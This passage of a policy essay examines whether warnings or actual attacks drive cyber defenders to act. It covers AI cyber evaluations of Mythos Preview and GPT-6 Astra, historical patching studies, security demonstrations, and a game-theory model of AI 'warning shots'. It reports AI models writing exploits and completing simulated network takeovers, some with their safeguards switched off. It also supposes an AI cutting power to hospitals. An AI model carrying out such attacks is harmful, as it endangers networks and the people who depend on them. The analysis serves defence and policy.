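If a model's success rate at each step of a 32-step attack rises slightly, from 90% to 98%, it goes from almost always failing to completing the attack about half the time. Real attacks are messier, because some steps are harder than others and a model can often try again, but AISI's first results show the same pattern. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Point Estimate notes that Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in its best attempt, so it had come close. But the number of complete takeovers, which network defenders mainly care about, rose from zero to three.

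The choice of scale can also hide how fast capabilities are growing. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. When the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth in the time horizon each year. People who said that Mythos was "on trend" were often saying, without meaning to, that it continued an alarming trend.

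AI seems to have crossed a practical threshold in writing exploits. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, cites a comparison in which Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits for the Firefox browser and Mythos Preview produced 181. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, writes that models went from mostly failing against real targets to being very good at attacking them. (He also co-wrote Epoch AI's analysis, so these are not two independent opinions.) Marcus objects that the Firefox test had the browser's sandbox turned off. A sandbox stops an attacker who has taken over one part of a program from reaching the rest of the computer, so the 181 exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine. But the sandbox was also off for Opus 4.6, which produced only two exploits.

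Human attackers may also need less skill than before. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), one user said that Mythos could find more "with a weaker prompt" than earlier models, which needed long and careful instructions. This is consistent with O'Connor and Roccia's complaint in *Mythos* that "you could already do this." They teach security professionals and could probably have got similar results from older models, but most criminals could not.

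In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan call the model "a real but incremental step." They add that people overlook large changes that happen in small steps, and that no model from five years earlier could have found these flaws. People often quote the essay to argue that the model crossed no threshold, but a small improvement in a model can make a large difference to an attacker. Schneier and Raghavan expect that cars, refrigerators and industrial equipment may suffer a few years of constant hacks, because owners rarely update them.

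### What seven months is worth

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, steady progress would have produced the same ability by about November 2026. Epoch AI's uncertainty range puts the date between July 2026 and May 2027. A company that had planned from the trend would have needed the same defenses, only about seven months earlier than it expected. Those months matter for software that its makers can fix in weeks, but they make hardly any difference to a factory whose control systems take ten years to replace, because it would not have been ready by either date.

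So in April, attackers' potential abilities jumped by some months, while most people's estimate of those abilities jumped by years. Wiblin similarly says that "we were sleeping on AI and cyber" and that Mythos woke people up. He also withdrew his earlier claim that the model could break into almost any computer on Earth, so some people had raised their estimates too far.

Perception jumped more than capability did, which makes the episode useful for comparing shocks with slow warnings. Swire's colleagues and Joyce's boards lived through the same growth in AI hacking, but the boards seem to have needed the shock. The gap also means that any measure of how strongly the world reacted to Mythos reflects a response to several years of progress, most of it made before April.

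Progress has not slowed since. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the April models as some of the largest jumps AISI had ever observed. It also found that the best models anyone can download and modify were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the level its safety policy treats most seriously. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the finished model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

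On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest simulation so far, which has stronger defenses than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The same month, the NCSC published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

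Companies release AI models one at a time, so even smooth progress reaches defenders in steps. With time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, a model released five months after the last one should have about twice its time horizon. This increase looks like a leap to anyone who pays attention only on release days, even though it follows the trend line on a graph. Defenders who wait for the next leap before acting will always be responding to a model that is already out.

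## Do administrators act on a warning or on an attack?

Rescorla's study of the OpenSSL flaw comes closest to directly testing what makes administrators install a patch. The same administrators received a warning on July 30, 2002 and news of an attack on September 13, and Rescorla monitored their servers throughout.

### 891 servers

Rescorla found the servers by searching Google for 10,000 words picked at random from a dictionary and keeping the secure websites that advertised OpenSSL. Somebody had tipped him off about the flaw, so he finished his first round of measurements within seven hours of the announcement. His test sent each server a message with one field that was one byte too long. Repaired servers rejected the message, while vulnerable ones accepted it without harm. He repeated the test twice a day for weeks. His probes looked like attacks to security software, and two administrators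 complained. He dropped their servers, which left 891.

He had reason to expect a good response. These administrators had chosen to run security software, their servers were open to the whole internet, and the flaw let an attacker take over completely. About 16% of the servers had the fix within a day. After that the pace dropped quickly, and a simple curve describes it well. If *V* is the percentage of servers still vulnerable *t* days after the announcement, then

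*V* = 36*e*^(−0.11*t*) + 60

The 60 is the percentage of servers whose administrators were never going to act on the announcement. The 36 is roughly the percentage whose administrators were going to act, and the exponential term means that about a tenth of those who hadn't yet done so did it each day, so half of them had finished in just over six days. (The two numbers add up to 96 rather than 100 because a smooth curve can't follow the rush on the first day.)

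| Days after announcement | Still vulnerable, by the curve | Fixed, by the curve | What Rescorla reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 76.7% | 23.3% | 23% fixed |
| 14 | 67.7% | 32.3% | Less than a third fixed |
| 45 (worm appears) | 60.3% | 39.7% | Almost 60% vulnerable |

Rescorla fitted the curve to the first four weeks only. The figure for day 45 is therefore a forecast, and it was right.

### What the worm changed

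Patching had almost stopped by the time the worm, called Slapper, appeared in mid-September. The share of servers still vulnerable fell by only two percentage points between day 25 and day 45. Because so few administrators were still patching, it is possible to estimate how many of the later fixes would have happened without the worm. The best guess is that about 60% of the servers would still have been vulnerable in October if the worm had not appeared.

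Instead, a second wave of patching began. Rescorla fitted another curve of the same shape, this time counting days from the worm's announcement:

*V* = 28*e*^(−*Bt*) + 33.1

The paper gives *B* as 0.008, which is almost certainly a misprint. With that value, 55% of the servers would still have been vulnerable after 30 days, and the worm would have made little difference. But the scale of the paper's graph runs down to 35%, and a value of 0.08 gives 35.6% on day 30. Rescorla's other statements also rule out the printed value. In *Due Diligence?*, posted under the name ekr on the technology site Slashdot, he said that a third of the servers were vulnerable two weeks after the worm's announcement. According to Lemos (2002), in *Security holes aren't being filled*, he told a reporter in November that three in ten were still vulnerable.

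With the corrected value, the vulnerable share fell by about 22 percentage points in the 20 days after the worm appeared, compared with two points in the 20 days before. It then leveled off at about a third of all servers. So the worm, or the news of it, prompted nearly half of the administrators who had ignored the original announcement to act.

Most of the administrators who patched in September had presumably only read about Slapper, which at the time could infect only Linux machines. They also received a second reminder about the flaw, and a reminder without a worm might have prompted some of them to patch too. Rescorla doubts that many had missed the first announcement, because news of the worm came through the same channels.

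An episode in August gives his view some support. The first fixed version of OpenSSL had a fault of its own that let an attacker crash the server, so the developers released further versions on August 8 and 9. This was a second announcement about the same software, without any attack, yet on day 27 fewer than 5% of the servers advertised the newest version. Repetition alone seems to have achieved very little, although the comparison isn't perfect, since the new fault was less serious, the news did not spread as widely, and some vendors never passed on the update.

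One benefit of waiting for the worm was that administrators installed the corrected version the first time. Waiting can be sensible, but only if the worm reaches somebody else first.

### Who patched, and when

Rescorla found that the best predictor of patching in the first wave was whether a server was already up to date. Administrators fixed 70% of the servers that had been running the latest version of OpenSSL, but only 30–40% of those running slightly older versions and none of those running the oldest.

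In the second wave, having the latest OpenSSL no longer made a clear difference. Having an up-to-date copy of Apache, the web server program, did. Apache had recently had a serious flaw of its own, and attack code for it was already circulating. Rescorla infers that an administrator with a current Apache but a vulnerable OpenSSL was somebody who patched in response to attacks and ignored mere announcements. He concludes that there were three groups of roughly equal size:

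- people who patch when they hear about a flaw;
- people who patch when an exploit for it starts to circulate;
- people who do neither.

The evidence for this answer is thin. It comes from one flaw, and the statistical model for the second wave fitted the data rather poorly. Few administrators with the latest OpenSSL were still vulnerable by September, so a difference among them would have been hard to detect. Rescorla says that confirming the three groups would require studying how the same administrators respond to several flaws.

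Hosting companies also made some of these decisions for many servers at once. Two of the largest drops in vulnerable servers during the first wave came when SecureSites and Verio each updated many customers' machines. Only 15% of Verio's servers were still vulnerable on day 27, compared with 71% of those on networks with one to four servers in the sample. Another host, Alabanza, ignored the original announcement and then fixed all its servers when the worm appeared, so part of the second wave came from one company's decision.

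Some administrators may have failed to act because the warnings were bad. They could have closed the hole without a patch by changing one line in a settings file to turn off an obsolete version of the encryption protocol, then restarting the server. Apparently, no more than ten of the 891 servers had this fix at any time. More than 90% of the vendors' advisories did not mention that only servers with the old protocol switched on were vulnerable. Other advisories told people to reinstall programs that the flaw didn't affect, which made the job look bigger than it was. An administrator who put off an afternoon of patching might well have made the five-minute settings change if someone had explained it.

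### The 40/40 rule

In June 2004, after someone recommended Rescorla's paper on a mailing list for network operators, Donelan (2004) replied in *Re: AV/FW Adoption Sudies* with what he had been calling "the 40/40 rule." He said that about 40% of vulnerable machines get the patch before an exploit appears, about 40% get it afterward, and 20% never get it. These numbers varied by only a couple of points, he said, whatever the severity of the flaw or the publicity. About 40% would have installed the patch before the exploit whether it came two weeks or six months after the patch.

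Donelan gave no data, so his claim is only an experienced operator's impression. Its first half matches Slapper almost exactly, but the second half fits less well because the worm prompted repairs on about 28% of the servers and left about a third vulnerable.

Rescorla's curve suggests why an operator might see the same share of machines patched each time an exploit arrives. Once patching has levelled off, about 40% of machines will be patched whether the exploit arrives in the second month or the sixth, compared with only 23% if it arrives after one week. Donelan's explanation was that people who are going to patch anyway do it sooner when exploits come sooner, but data from one set of servers and one worm can't test that.

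Rescorla, writing as Ekr in the same discussion, pointed out that because of the flat stretch, an exploit keeps roughly the same value for a long time after the first two or three weeks, so an attacker loses little by waiting to use it.

Donelan also thought that patching happens in clusters, with each team patching nearly all of its computers or nearly none, whether it manages ten or a thousand. He warned people not to "mistake size for better managed." The large hosts in Rescorla's sample did respond better on average, but Alabanza shows that a big company can also leave all its machines vulnerable.

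### Code Red and a worm with a timetable

The Code Red worm of 2001 gave administrators an attack and then a warning with an exact date. On July 19 it infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st, so everybody who followed the news knew it was due back on August 1.

In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) measured how many of the computers infected by the worm were later patched. Each day from July 24 to August 28, they checked 10,000 of these computers, chosen at random. Between July 24 and July 31, the number of patched machines grew by an average of 1.5% a day, despite heavy national coverage of the worm's expected return. By the end of July, only 32% had the patch. Once the worm started spreading again, the share rose to 64%. They concluded that it seems to take "a global,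 catastrophic incident" to make people respond to a known threat.

Because the warning came with a date, this seems even stronger evidence than Slapper that administrators act on attacks rather than warnings, but patching had not levelled off before August 1, as it had in Rescorla's study. If the 1.5% a day means percentage points, patching at that pace would have reached 64% around August 21, while the survey was still running, even without a second outbreak. But patching normally slows over time, so a steady pace was unlikely, and Moore and colleagues say the large increase came only after August 1. A second, more dangerous worm also began using the same flaw on August 4. It left a back door that let anybody control the computer, which may have persuaded people to patch when the original worm had not.

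The slow response in July is also hard to explain as a preference for attacks over warnings. The worm had already infected every computer in the survey, yet about two thirds still lacked the patch twelve days later.

Many of them probably didn't know that it had happened. The number of active infected computers rose sharply at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which is not how web servers behave. Moore and colleagues suspect that many were ordinary office computers whose users didn't know they were running web server software. The worm was also stored only in memory, so restarting a computer removed it but left the flaw in place.

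Patching rates also varied widely by country. By August 14, about 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60% of those in the United States had the patch, but only 20% in Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues attribute this to poor communication with countries where people don't speak English. University networks in the ".edu" domain reached 81%. Some internet providers blocked the worm's traffic and contacted customers whose computers were spreading it, and that contact may have led to part of the improvement in August.

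The date failed to prompt action here, although dates worked well against weak encryption. A website owner who ignored the SHA-1 deadline lost visitors, but the owner of a computer infected with Code Red usually lost very little, since the worm mostly used it to attack other people.

### Heartbleed and a fast response without a worm

Administrators patched Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw of April 2014, much faster than they had patched the 2002 flaw, and no worm ever used Heartbleed. For *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites repeatedly, starting two days after the announcement. Nobody had scanned the sites before then, so the researchers used the software each site ran to estimate that 24–55% of those offering encrypted connections had been vulnerable at first. In the first scan 11% were still vulnerable, and by June 4 about 3%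 were.

After Heartbleed, administrators fixed somewhere between half and four fifths of the vulnerable sites within two days, whereas in 2002 they took two weeks to fix a third. Two months after Heartbleed, only about 6–13% of the originally vulnerable sites remained so. In 2002, a third of the servers Rescorla studied were still vulnerable after both the announcement and the worm. The scanner missed perhaps one in ten vulnerable servers, which is far too few to explain the difference.

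Heartbleed may not count as a pure warning, because attackers began trying to exploit it less than 24 hours after the announcement. Durumeric and colleagues eventually recorded attempts from almost 700 sources. The flaw was also very easy to exploit. Rescorla's first two groups, those who respond to announcements and those who respond to exploits, would both have had a reason to act in the same week.

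The largest sites moved too quickly for this to be the whole explanation. At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites had been vulnerable, and 22 hours after the announcement only five still were. Some companies patched even earlier. Google patched its servers on March 21, the day one of its employees found the flaw, and the web companies Cloudflare and Akamai patched theirs after private notices, days before the public announcement. These companies had staff whose job was to deal with such news, and they did not need an attack to make them act.

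Smaller sites behaved more like those of 2002, and their patching slowed sharply after about two weeks. Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting or cloud companies, held more than half of the internet's vulnerable servers. In late April a few of these companies updated their machines, and the number of vulnerable servers fell by almost half in a day.

Attackers might have copied a server's secret key before it was patched, so a careful owner also had to create a new key and get a new certificate, the file that proves a website's identity. Of the popular sites still vulnerable after two days, 73% installed the patch within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that replaced them, 14% reused the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

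Durumeric and colleagues compared Heartbleed with a 2008 flaw in Debian, a version of Linux, that had definitely made people's keys guessable. Site owners patched Heartbleed faster than owners in 2008 had replaced their keys, but they replaced their certificates more slowly. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that owners skipped this work because key theft was only a possibility. This is some of the best evidence that a threat has to look definite before even people who are already paying attention will act.

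#### A warning addressed to one person

Three weeks after the announcement, when patching had almost stopped, Durumeric and colleagues ran an experiment on about 150,000 of the machines that were still vulnerable. They wrote to the operators in two waves, using the second group as a comparison until it was contacted. Operators who had received a message were 47% more likely to patch.

This result deserves a lot of weight because the study had a comparison group. The operators had already seen weeks of publicity and attempted attacks. The message told them only that their own server was still vulnerable. It reported no new attack, yet it made a large difference. Some operators who seem indifferent to warnings must simply not know which machines the warnings apply to.

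It also suggests that the second wave of 2002 was not purely a reaction to danger. News of the worm may have made some administrators check their servers for the first time. But most operators who received a message about Heartbleed probably didn't act on it, or at least not soon, so personal warnings have limits.

### When attackers are using every flaw on the list

Slapper and Code Red each exploited one famous flaw. Administrators now have CISA's KEV catalog, a long list of flaws that attackers are using, and each new entry is a small shock for anybody who runs the affected product.

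If organizations patch the flaws on CISA's list faster than other flaws, news of an attack may not be the reason. CISA lists a flaw because attackers have used it, and attackers prefer serious flaws in popular products. Organizations would probably patch those faster even without a list. CISA also sets deadlines for federal agencies, so a difference in speed might reflect the deadlines.

Following the same flaws before and after CISA lists them is more informative. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) does this with more than a billion records from Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws. An "instance" is one flaw on one machine, and the time runs from the day CISA added the flaw to its catalog.

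| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of listed flaws | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Fixed before listing | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Fixed in the four weeks after listing | About 56% | About 53% |
| Still open after four weeks | 27% | 35% |

The third row is 100 minus the other two percentages. At first sight, this is strong evidence that administrators respond more to attacks than to warnings, since organizations made roughly three to four times as many repairs in the month after listing as in all the time before it.

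The timing of repairs does not show that administrators act only on attacks. CISA often lists a flaw within days of its disclosure, and attackers are sometimes using it before a patch exists, so administrators may have had little time to act on the warning alone. Many of the repairs after listing would have happened anyway in a monthly update. Abbasi also describes a minority of organizations that consistently patch before the listing, using the same advisories as everybody else. Like the administrators who kept OpenSSL up to date in 2002, they respond to warnings routinely.

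The last row, which is more relevant to the present, shows that organizations were slower in 2025 than in 2024 to fix flaws they knew attackers were using. This suggests that proof of an attack is not enough to make people patch.

### About four flaws a year

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* shows the same decline among organizations. The American telecoms company gathers data from security firms and police forces every year. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the patching figures cover more than 13,000 organizations, and gives the number of listed flaws that the median organization had to fix.

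| | Previous year | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws to fix, median organization | 11 | 16 |
| Share fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Implied number fully fixed | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Median time to a full fix, from detection | 32 days | 43 days |

The third row is 0.38 × 11 and 0.26 × 16, both about four. It looks as though the typical organization could fully fix about four of these flaws a year, and when attackers gave it five more, it still fixed about four and fell further behind.

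The calculation is rough because it multiplies a median by a share that covers all the organizations together, so the result may not describe any real organization. A large company with hundreds of listed flaws affects the share much more than it affects the median. "Fully fixed" is also a strict standard. If a company patches 990 of its 1,000 laptops, the flaw still counts as unfixed.

According to Abbasi's figures, which come from the data Qualys supplied to Verizon, organizations closed about 216 million instances within four weeks of listing in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025. That is an increase of nearly 60%, but the number of instances they faced grew by 78%. Some of the extra repairs may come from Qualys having more customers or from automatic updates, which can close many instances with little effort. The median time to close an instance stayed at nine days, much shorter than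 Verizon's 43 days, probably because a flaw isn't fully fixed until someone has found and updated the last forgotten machine.

So capacity grew, but more slowly than the work. This is consistent with Verizon's explanation, reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), that patching slowed because the number of flaws rose. The increase in repairs and the growing threat make it hard to argue that organizations cared less about known attacks than they had the year before. The share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%, making flaws the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report.

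Verizon suggests that there may be a natural limit to how fast organizations can patch while people have to approve each step, and Abbasi calls for automated repairs instead. Qualys sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that recommendation. But patching does seem to have remained slow. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Verizon found that organizations "at their very best" fix 30–40% of listed instances in the first week after detecting them. In 2002, Rescorla's administrators fixed 23% in the first week after an announcement, when there had been no attack. The two figures measure different things, but both are below half, despite 24 years of improvements in tools.

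If administrators lack capacity, another shock will prompt less patching than the experience of 2002 suggests. Slapper prompted a second wave partly because it was one worm with one patch, which an administrator who had put off the job could install that afternoon. An administrator with 16 flaws already under attack can fix a seventeenth only by postponing another, unless the shock also brings more staff or better tools. News of an attack helps people decide what to patch first, as it did for Schneier's overworked administrators in 2005, but not when every flaw on their list is under attack.

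Verizon's data run from November 1, 2024 to October 31, 2025, ending more than five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon had largely compiled the report by the time of the announcement. Before AI models began finding thousands of new flaws, organizations were already falling behind in fixing the ones attackers were using.

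## Can a demonstration do the work of an attack?

A convincing demonstration might get defenders to act without anyone having to suffer an attack first. Three famous demonstrations between 1997 and 2010 are useful to compare because experts had warned about each weakness for years, so they learned little from the demonstrations.

### Eligible Receiver 97

By 1997 the Pentagon had plenty of evidence that outsiders could get into its computers. Congress's auditors testified in GAO's *Information Security* (1996) that the Pentagon might have faced 250,000 attacks in 1995. One of its agencies, attacking Pentagon systems as a test, got in 65% of the time. In 1994 two hackers had attacked an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, more than 150 times and forced the lab's whole network offline for several days.

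In November 1996, a Pentagon advisory board recommended more than 50 actions. Officials adopted some of them, but GAO's *DOD's Information Assurance Efforts* (1998) reports that they chose to wait until the threat "matures" before building a basic network that could survive an attack.

From June 9 to 13, 1997, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a no-notice exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, in which an NSA team played hackers working for hostile countries. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, the team only simulated attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines, but it actually broke into military computers, using common hacking tools. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) quotes one of the exercise's leaders as saying that the defenders were "on the run" by the third day, although the attackers had used only about 30% of what they had prepared.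 In *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure* (Minihan, 1998), the NSA's director told the Senate that fewer than thirty people with little money could do considerable damage.

The Pentagon's own tests had already shown that break-ins usually worked. The exercise also showed that nobody was responsible for stopping them. In the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), General John Campbell recalls a meeting at which the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, asked about 30 people who was in charge, and nobody was.

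In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 U.S. military systems, in an episode investigators named Solar Sunrise. The United States was sending Marines to the Persian Gulf for a possible war with Iraq, and some of the intruders' traffic came through one of the few internet gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). For three weeks officials could not rule out an Iraqi attack. The intruders turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California and a teenager in Israel who had coached them.

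Decisions then came faster. The FBI had set up a national center for protecting infrastructure that same month, and a presidential directive formally authorized it in May. On July 23, the Joint Chiefs ordered the creation of a task force to defend the Pentagon's networks, according to the official history of the unit, later called JTF-GNO. The task force began work on December 30.

Accounts differ on whether the exercise or the intrusions deserve the credit. Campbell, the task force's first commander, told Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999) that it grew out of the exercise and that the intrusions reinforced awareness. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) gives the intrusions a larger role because they confirmed the exercise's findings and "drove home the need" for a response. The dates slightly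 favor the intrusions, because the order came five months after they ended and thirteen months after the exercise. But Campbell's staff had been working on the exercise's lessons in the meantime, and the order would probably have taken longer without that work. The presidential directive owed much to a commission that had started work in 1996, before either event.

Solar Sunrise was hardly a harmful attack, since the teenagers reached no classified systems and damaged no data. But unlike the exercise, it involved an unknown enemy and had no end date known in advance.

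Neither event made the networks secure. The teenagers used a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system, and eight months after the exercise some administrators still hadn't installed the basic patch for it. GAO's *DOD Information Security* (1999) found that weaknesses remained in every general area GAO had criticized in 1996, although one Pentagon agency had fixed thousands of them. GAO finished its checks two months after the task force started, too soon to judge the task force.

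### The machine that broke DES

DES was the US government's standard cipher for unclassified data from 1977, and banks used it too. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average. Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet then broke DES messages in public contests, taking 96 days in 1997 and 39 days in early 1998.

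American officials still maintained that DES was very hard to break, and export rules restricted the sale of stronger encryption abroad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, set out to prove the officials wrong. It spent less than $250,000 to build a machine whose 1,856 custom chips together tested about 90 billion keys a second. In July 1998 the machine found a key in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, because at that speed a full search takes about nine days and an average one half as long.

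NIST announced its search for a successor to DES in January 1997, and the deadline for submitting candidates passed a month before the machine succeeded, so the machine did not prompt the search. NIST chose a winner in October 2000 and published the new standard, AES, in November 2001.

The machine may have had more influence on what people did while they waited for a replacement. After July 1998 it was hard to argue that a spy agency or a rich criminal couldn't read DES messages. In 1999 NIST limited ordinary DES to old systems and recommended Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, for everything else. But NIST didn't withdraw DES completely until 2005, seven years after the demonstration. The replacement was already under way when the proof arrived, as it was with the SHA-1 collision of 2017.

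### Firesheep

In 2010 many websites encrypted only the login page. After login, the browser identified the user by sending a cookie, a short piece of text issued by the site, with every request. On an open Wi-Fi network, anyone nearby could copy the cookie and use the account without the password.

Robert Graham, a security researcher, had demonstrated this at a conference in 2007. In 2009, 38 researchers and privacy experts wrote to Google asking it to encrypt all of Gmail by default. Google did so in January 2010, just as it disclosed that hackers in China had broken into its systems.

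On October 24, 2010, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for Firefox. It listed the accounts in use on the local network and let the user open one by double-clicking it. People downloaded Firesheep more than 100,000 times in about a day. Butler said websites had ignored their responsibility to protect users for too long.

Facebook began offering optional encryption across its whole site in January 2011, and Twitter did the same in March. Both companies responded quickly to a problem they could have fixed years earlier. But Firesheep wasn't the only pressure on them. Facebook, for instance, had just learned that someone in Tunisia was stealing users' passwords on a national scale.

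An optional setting also protects only the people who turn it on. Facebook didn't finish making encryption the default until 2013, and by Mozilla's count only half of the pages people loaded in Firefox were encrypted by early 2017. By then Edward Snowden had revealed how much internet traffic the NSA was collecting, and a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt was giving away the certificates that websites once had to buy. Firesheep probably deserves a good deal of credit for the encryption options that sites offered in 2011, but much less for the later spread of encryption across the web.

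| | Known beforehand | What the demonstration added | Who had to act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver 97 | Break-ins were common and usually worked | Nobody was in charge of the defense | Pentagon leaders, then administrators | A task force in 18 months, after real intrusions; many old weaknesses remained |
| DES machine | The key was too short | A real machine at a modest price | NIST, then everyone using DES | Limits on DES in 1999; AES in 2001, from a search begun in 1997 |
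| Firesheep | Anyone on the network could copy cookies | No skill needed | Each website | Optional encryption at large sites within months; wide use years later |

Defenders in all of these cases made decisions without needing to see serious harm first. The demonstrations were least effective where the remedy required work from many people outside the intended audience. Hamre could create an office himself, for example, but patching every Solaris machine depended on many others.

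### The dispute over full disclosure

Firesheep also gave 100,000 people a tool for breaking into other people's accounts. People were arguing about whether this is an acceptable way to get something fixed long before computers existed. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two of England's most respected locks in London, and people complained that he was teaching thieves. A book on locks published two years later argued that thieves already knew more about the subject than honest people could teach them.

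In computer security, full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw, sometimes with a working exploit, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The Bugtraq mailing list began in 1993 as a place to do this. Many of its users were frustrated with CERT, which kept reports secret while vendors took as long as they liked to fix the flaws.

The best evidence for publishing flaws comes from Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, who studied vendors' patching times in 2010. They found that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. A vendor that knows about a secret flaw can leave its customers exposed with little harm to itself, but customers can complain once the flaw is public.

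The best evidence against public demonstrations is that attackers use the details. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, blamed "information anarchy" for Code Red, Nimda and other worms, which used flaws that researchers had described in public. SQL Slammer was an even clearer case, because its author seems to have adapted sample code that David Litchfield, who discovered the flaw, had presented at a conference after Microsoft released the patch. Litchfield then said publicly that he was reconsidering whether to release such code. Attacks also surged after the secret flaws that Bilge and Dumitraş studied became public.

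Keeping quiet doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar found in 2006 that releasing a patch for an unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then declined. Litchfield waited for the patch before demonstrating the flaw, but the Slammer worm still spread.

The field has mostly settled on a compromise: the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fixed period. CERT/CC adopted a limit of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, started in 2014 with a limit of 90 days. It reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Other things may have sped vendors up too, but these figures suggest that a deadline backed by the threat of public embarrassment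 can achieve much of what immediate publication does, without giving attackers details of unfixed flaws.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview followed similar reasoning. In a way, Eligible Receiver did too, and most of its documents stayed classified for two decades. A demonstration can remain secret if the people who see it have the authority to fix the problem. The DES machine and Firesheep had to be public because their builders had no authority to make anyone fix the problems they had shown.

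### Warning shots and the race to build AI

People who work on AI governance debate a similar question about "warning shots", which are limited disasters, such as an AI system cutting power to hospitals, that frighten people into preventing much larger ones. Unlike a demonstration, a warning shot does real harm, but it is still only evidence of the catastrophe they worry about most.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot would not slow the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The model has two equally capable players, such as the United States and China. One deploys AGI first and becomes the leader, while the other becomes the follower. Suppose that

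- *V* is the value of AGI that works safely;
- *π* is the chance that it is safe;
- *D* is the cost to each player if it isn't;
- *I* is the leader's investment;
- *S* is the follower's share of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both because an AGI catastrophe hurts everyone, so it cancels out when a player compares the two payoffs to decide whether to lead or follow. If *S* is zero, leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

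A player who wants a positive expected payoff should wait until *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region," where each player deploys despite expecting a loss.

If a warning shot convinces both players that *D* is larger than they thought, the first threshold stays where it was and the second rises, so the gap widens. The model predicts acceleration if a player also believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. A larger *D* then makes it more urgent to keep the rival from going first, and the threshold for deploying falls to (*I* − *D*(*π*self − *π*rival))/*π*self. With some made-up numbers, *I* = 10 and *π* = 80%, the thresholds are:

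| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy to beat an equally safe rival | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Deploy only if the expected payoff is positive | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Deploy to beat a rival with a 75% chance of being safe | 6.25 | 0 |

In the last row, a difference of five percentage points is enough to make a frightened player deploy at any value of *V*. This condition is plausible, since leaders of several AI companies have justified building AI partly by arguing that others would be less careful.

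The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway. In the example, suppose *V* is 20 and *D* is 100. The leader expects −14 and the follower −20, so each would rather lead. But both would do better if neither deployed, because each would then get zero. Tan defends the assumption by saying the race is already under way. In a 2025 RAND model that Tan discusses, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon examine the choice before the race starts and find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of going first. Under those conditions, a warning shot that raised *D* might bring the players to an agreement.

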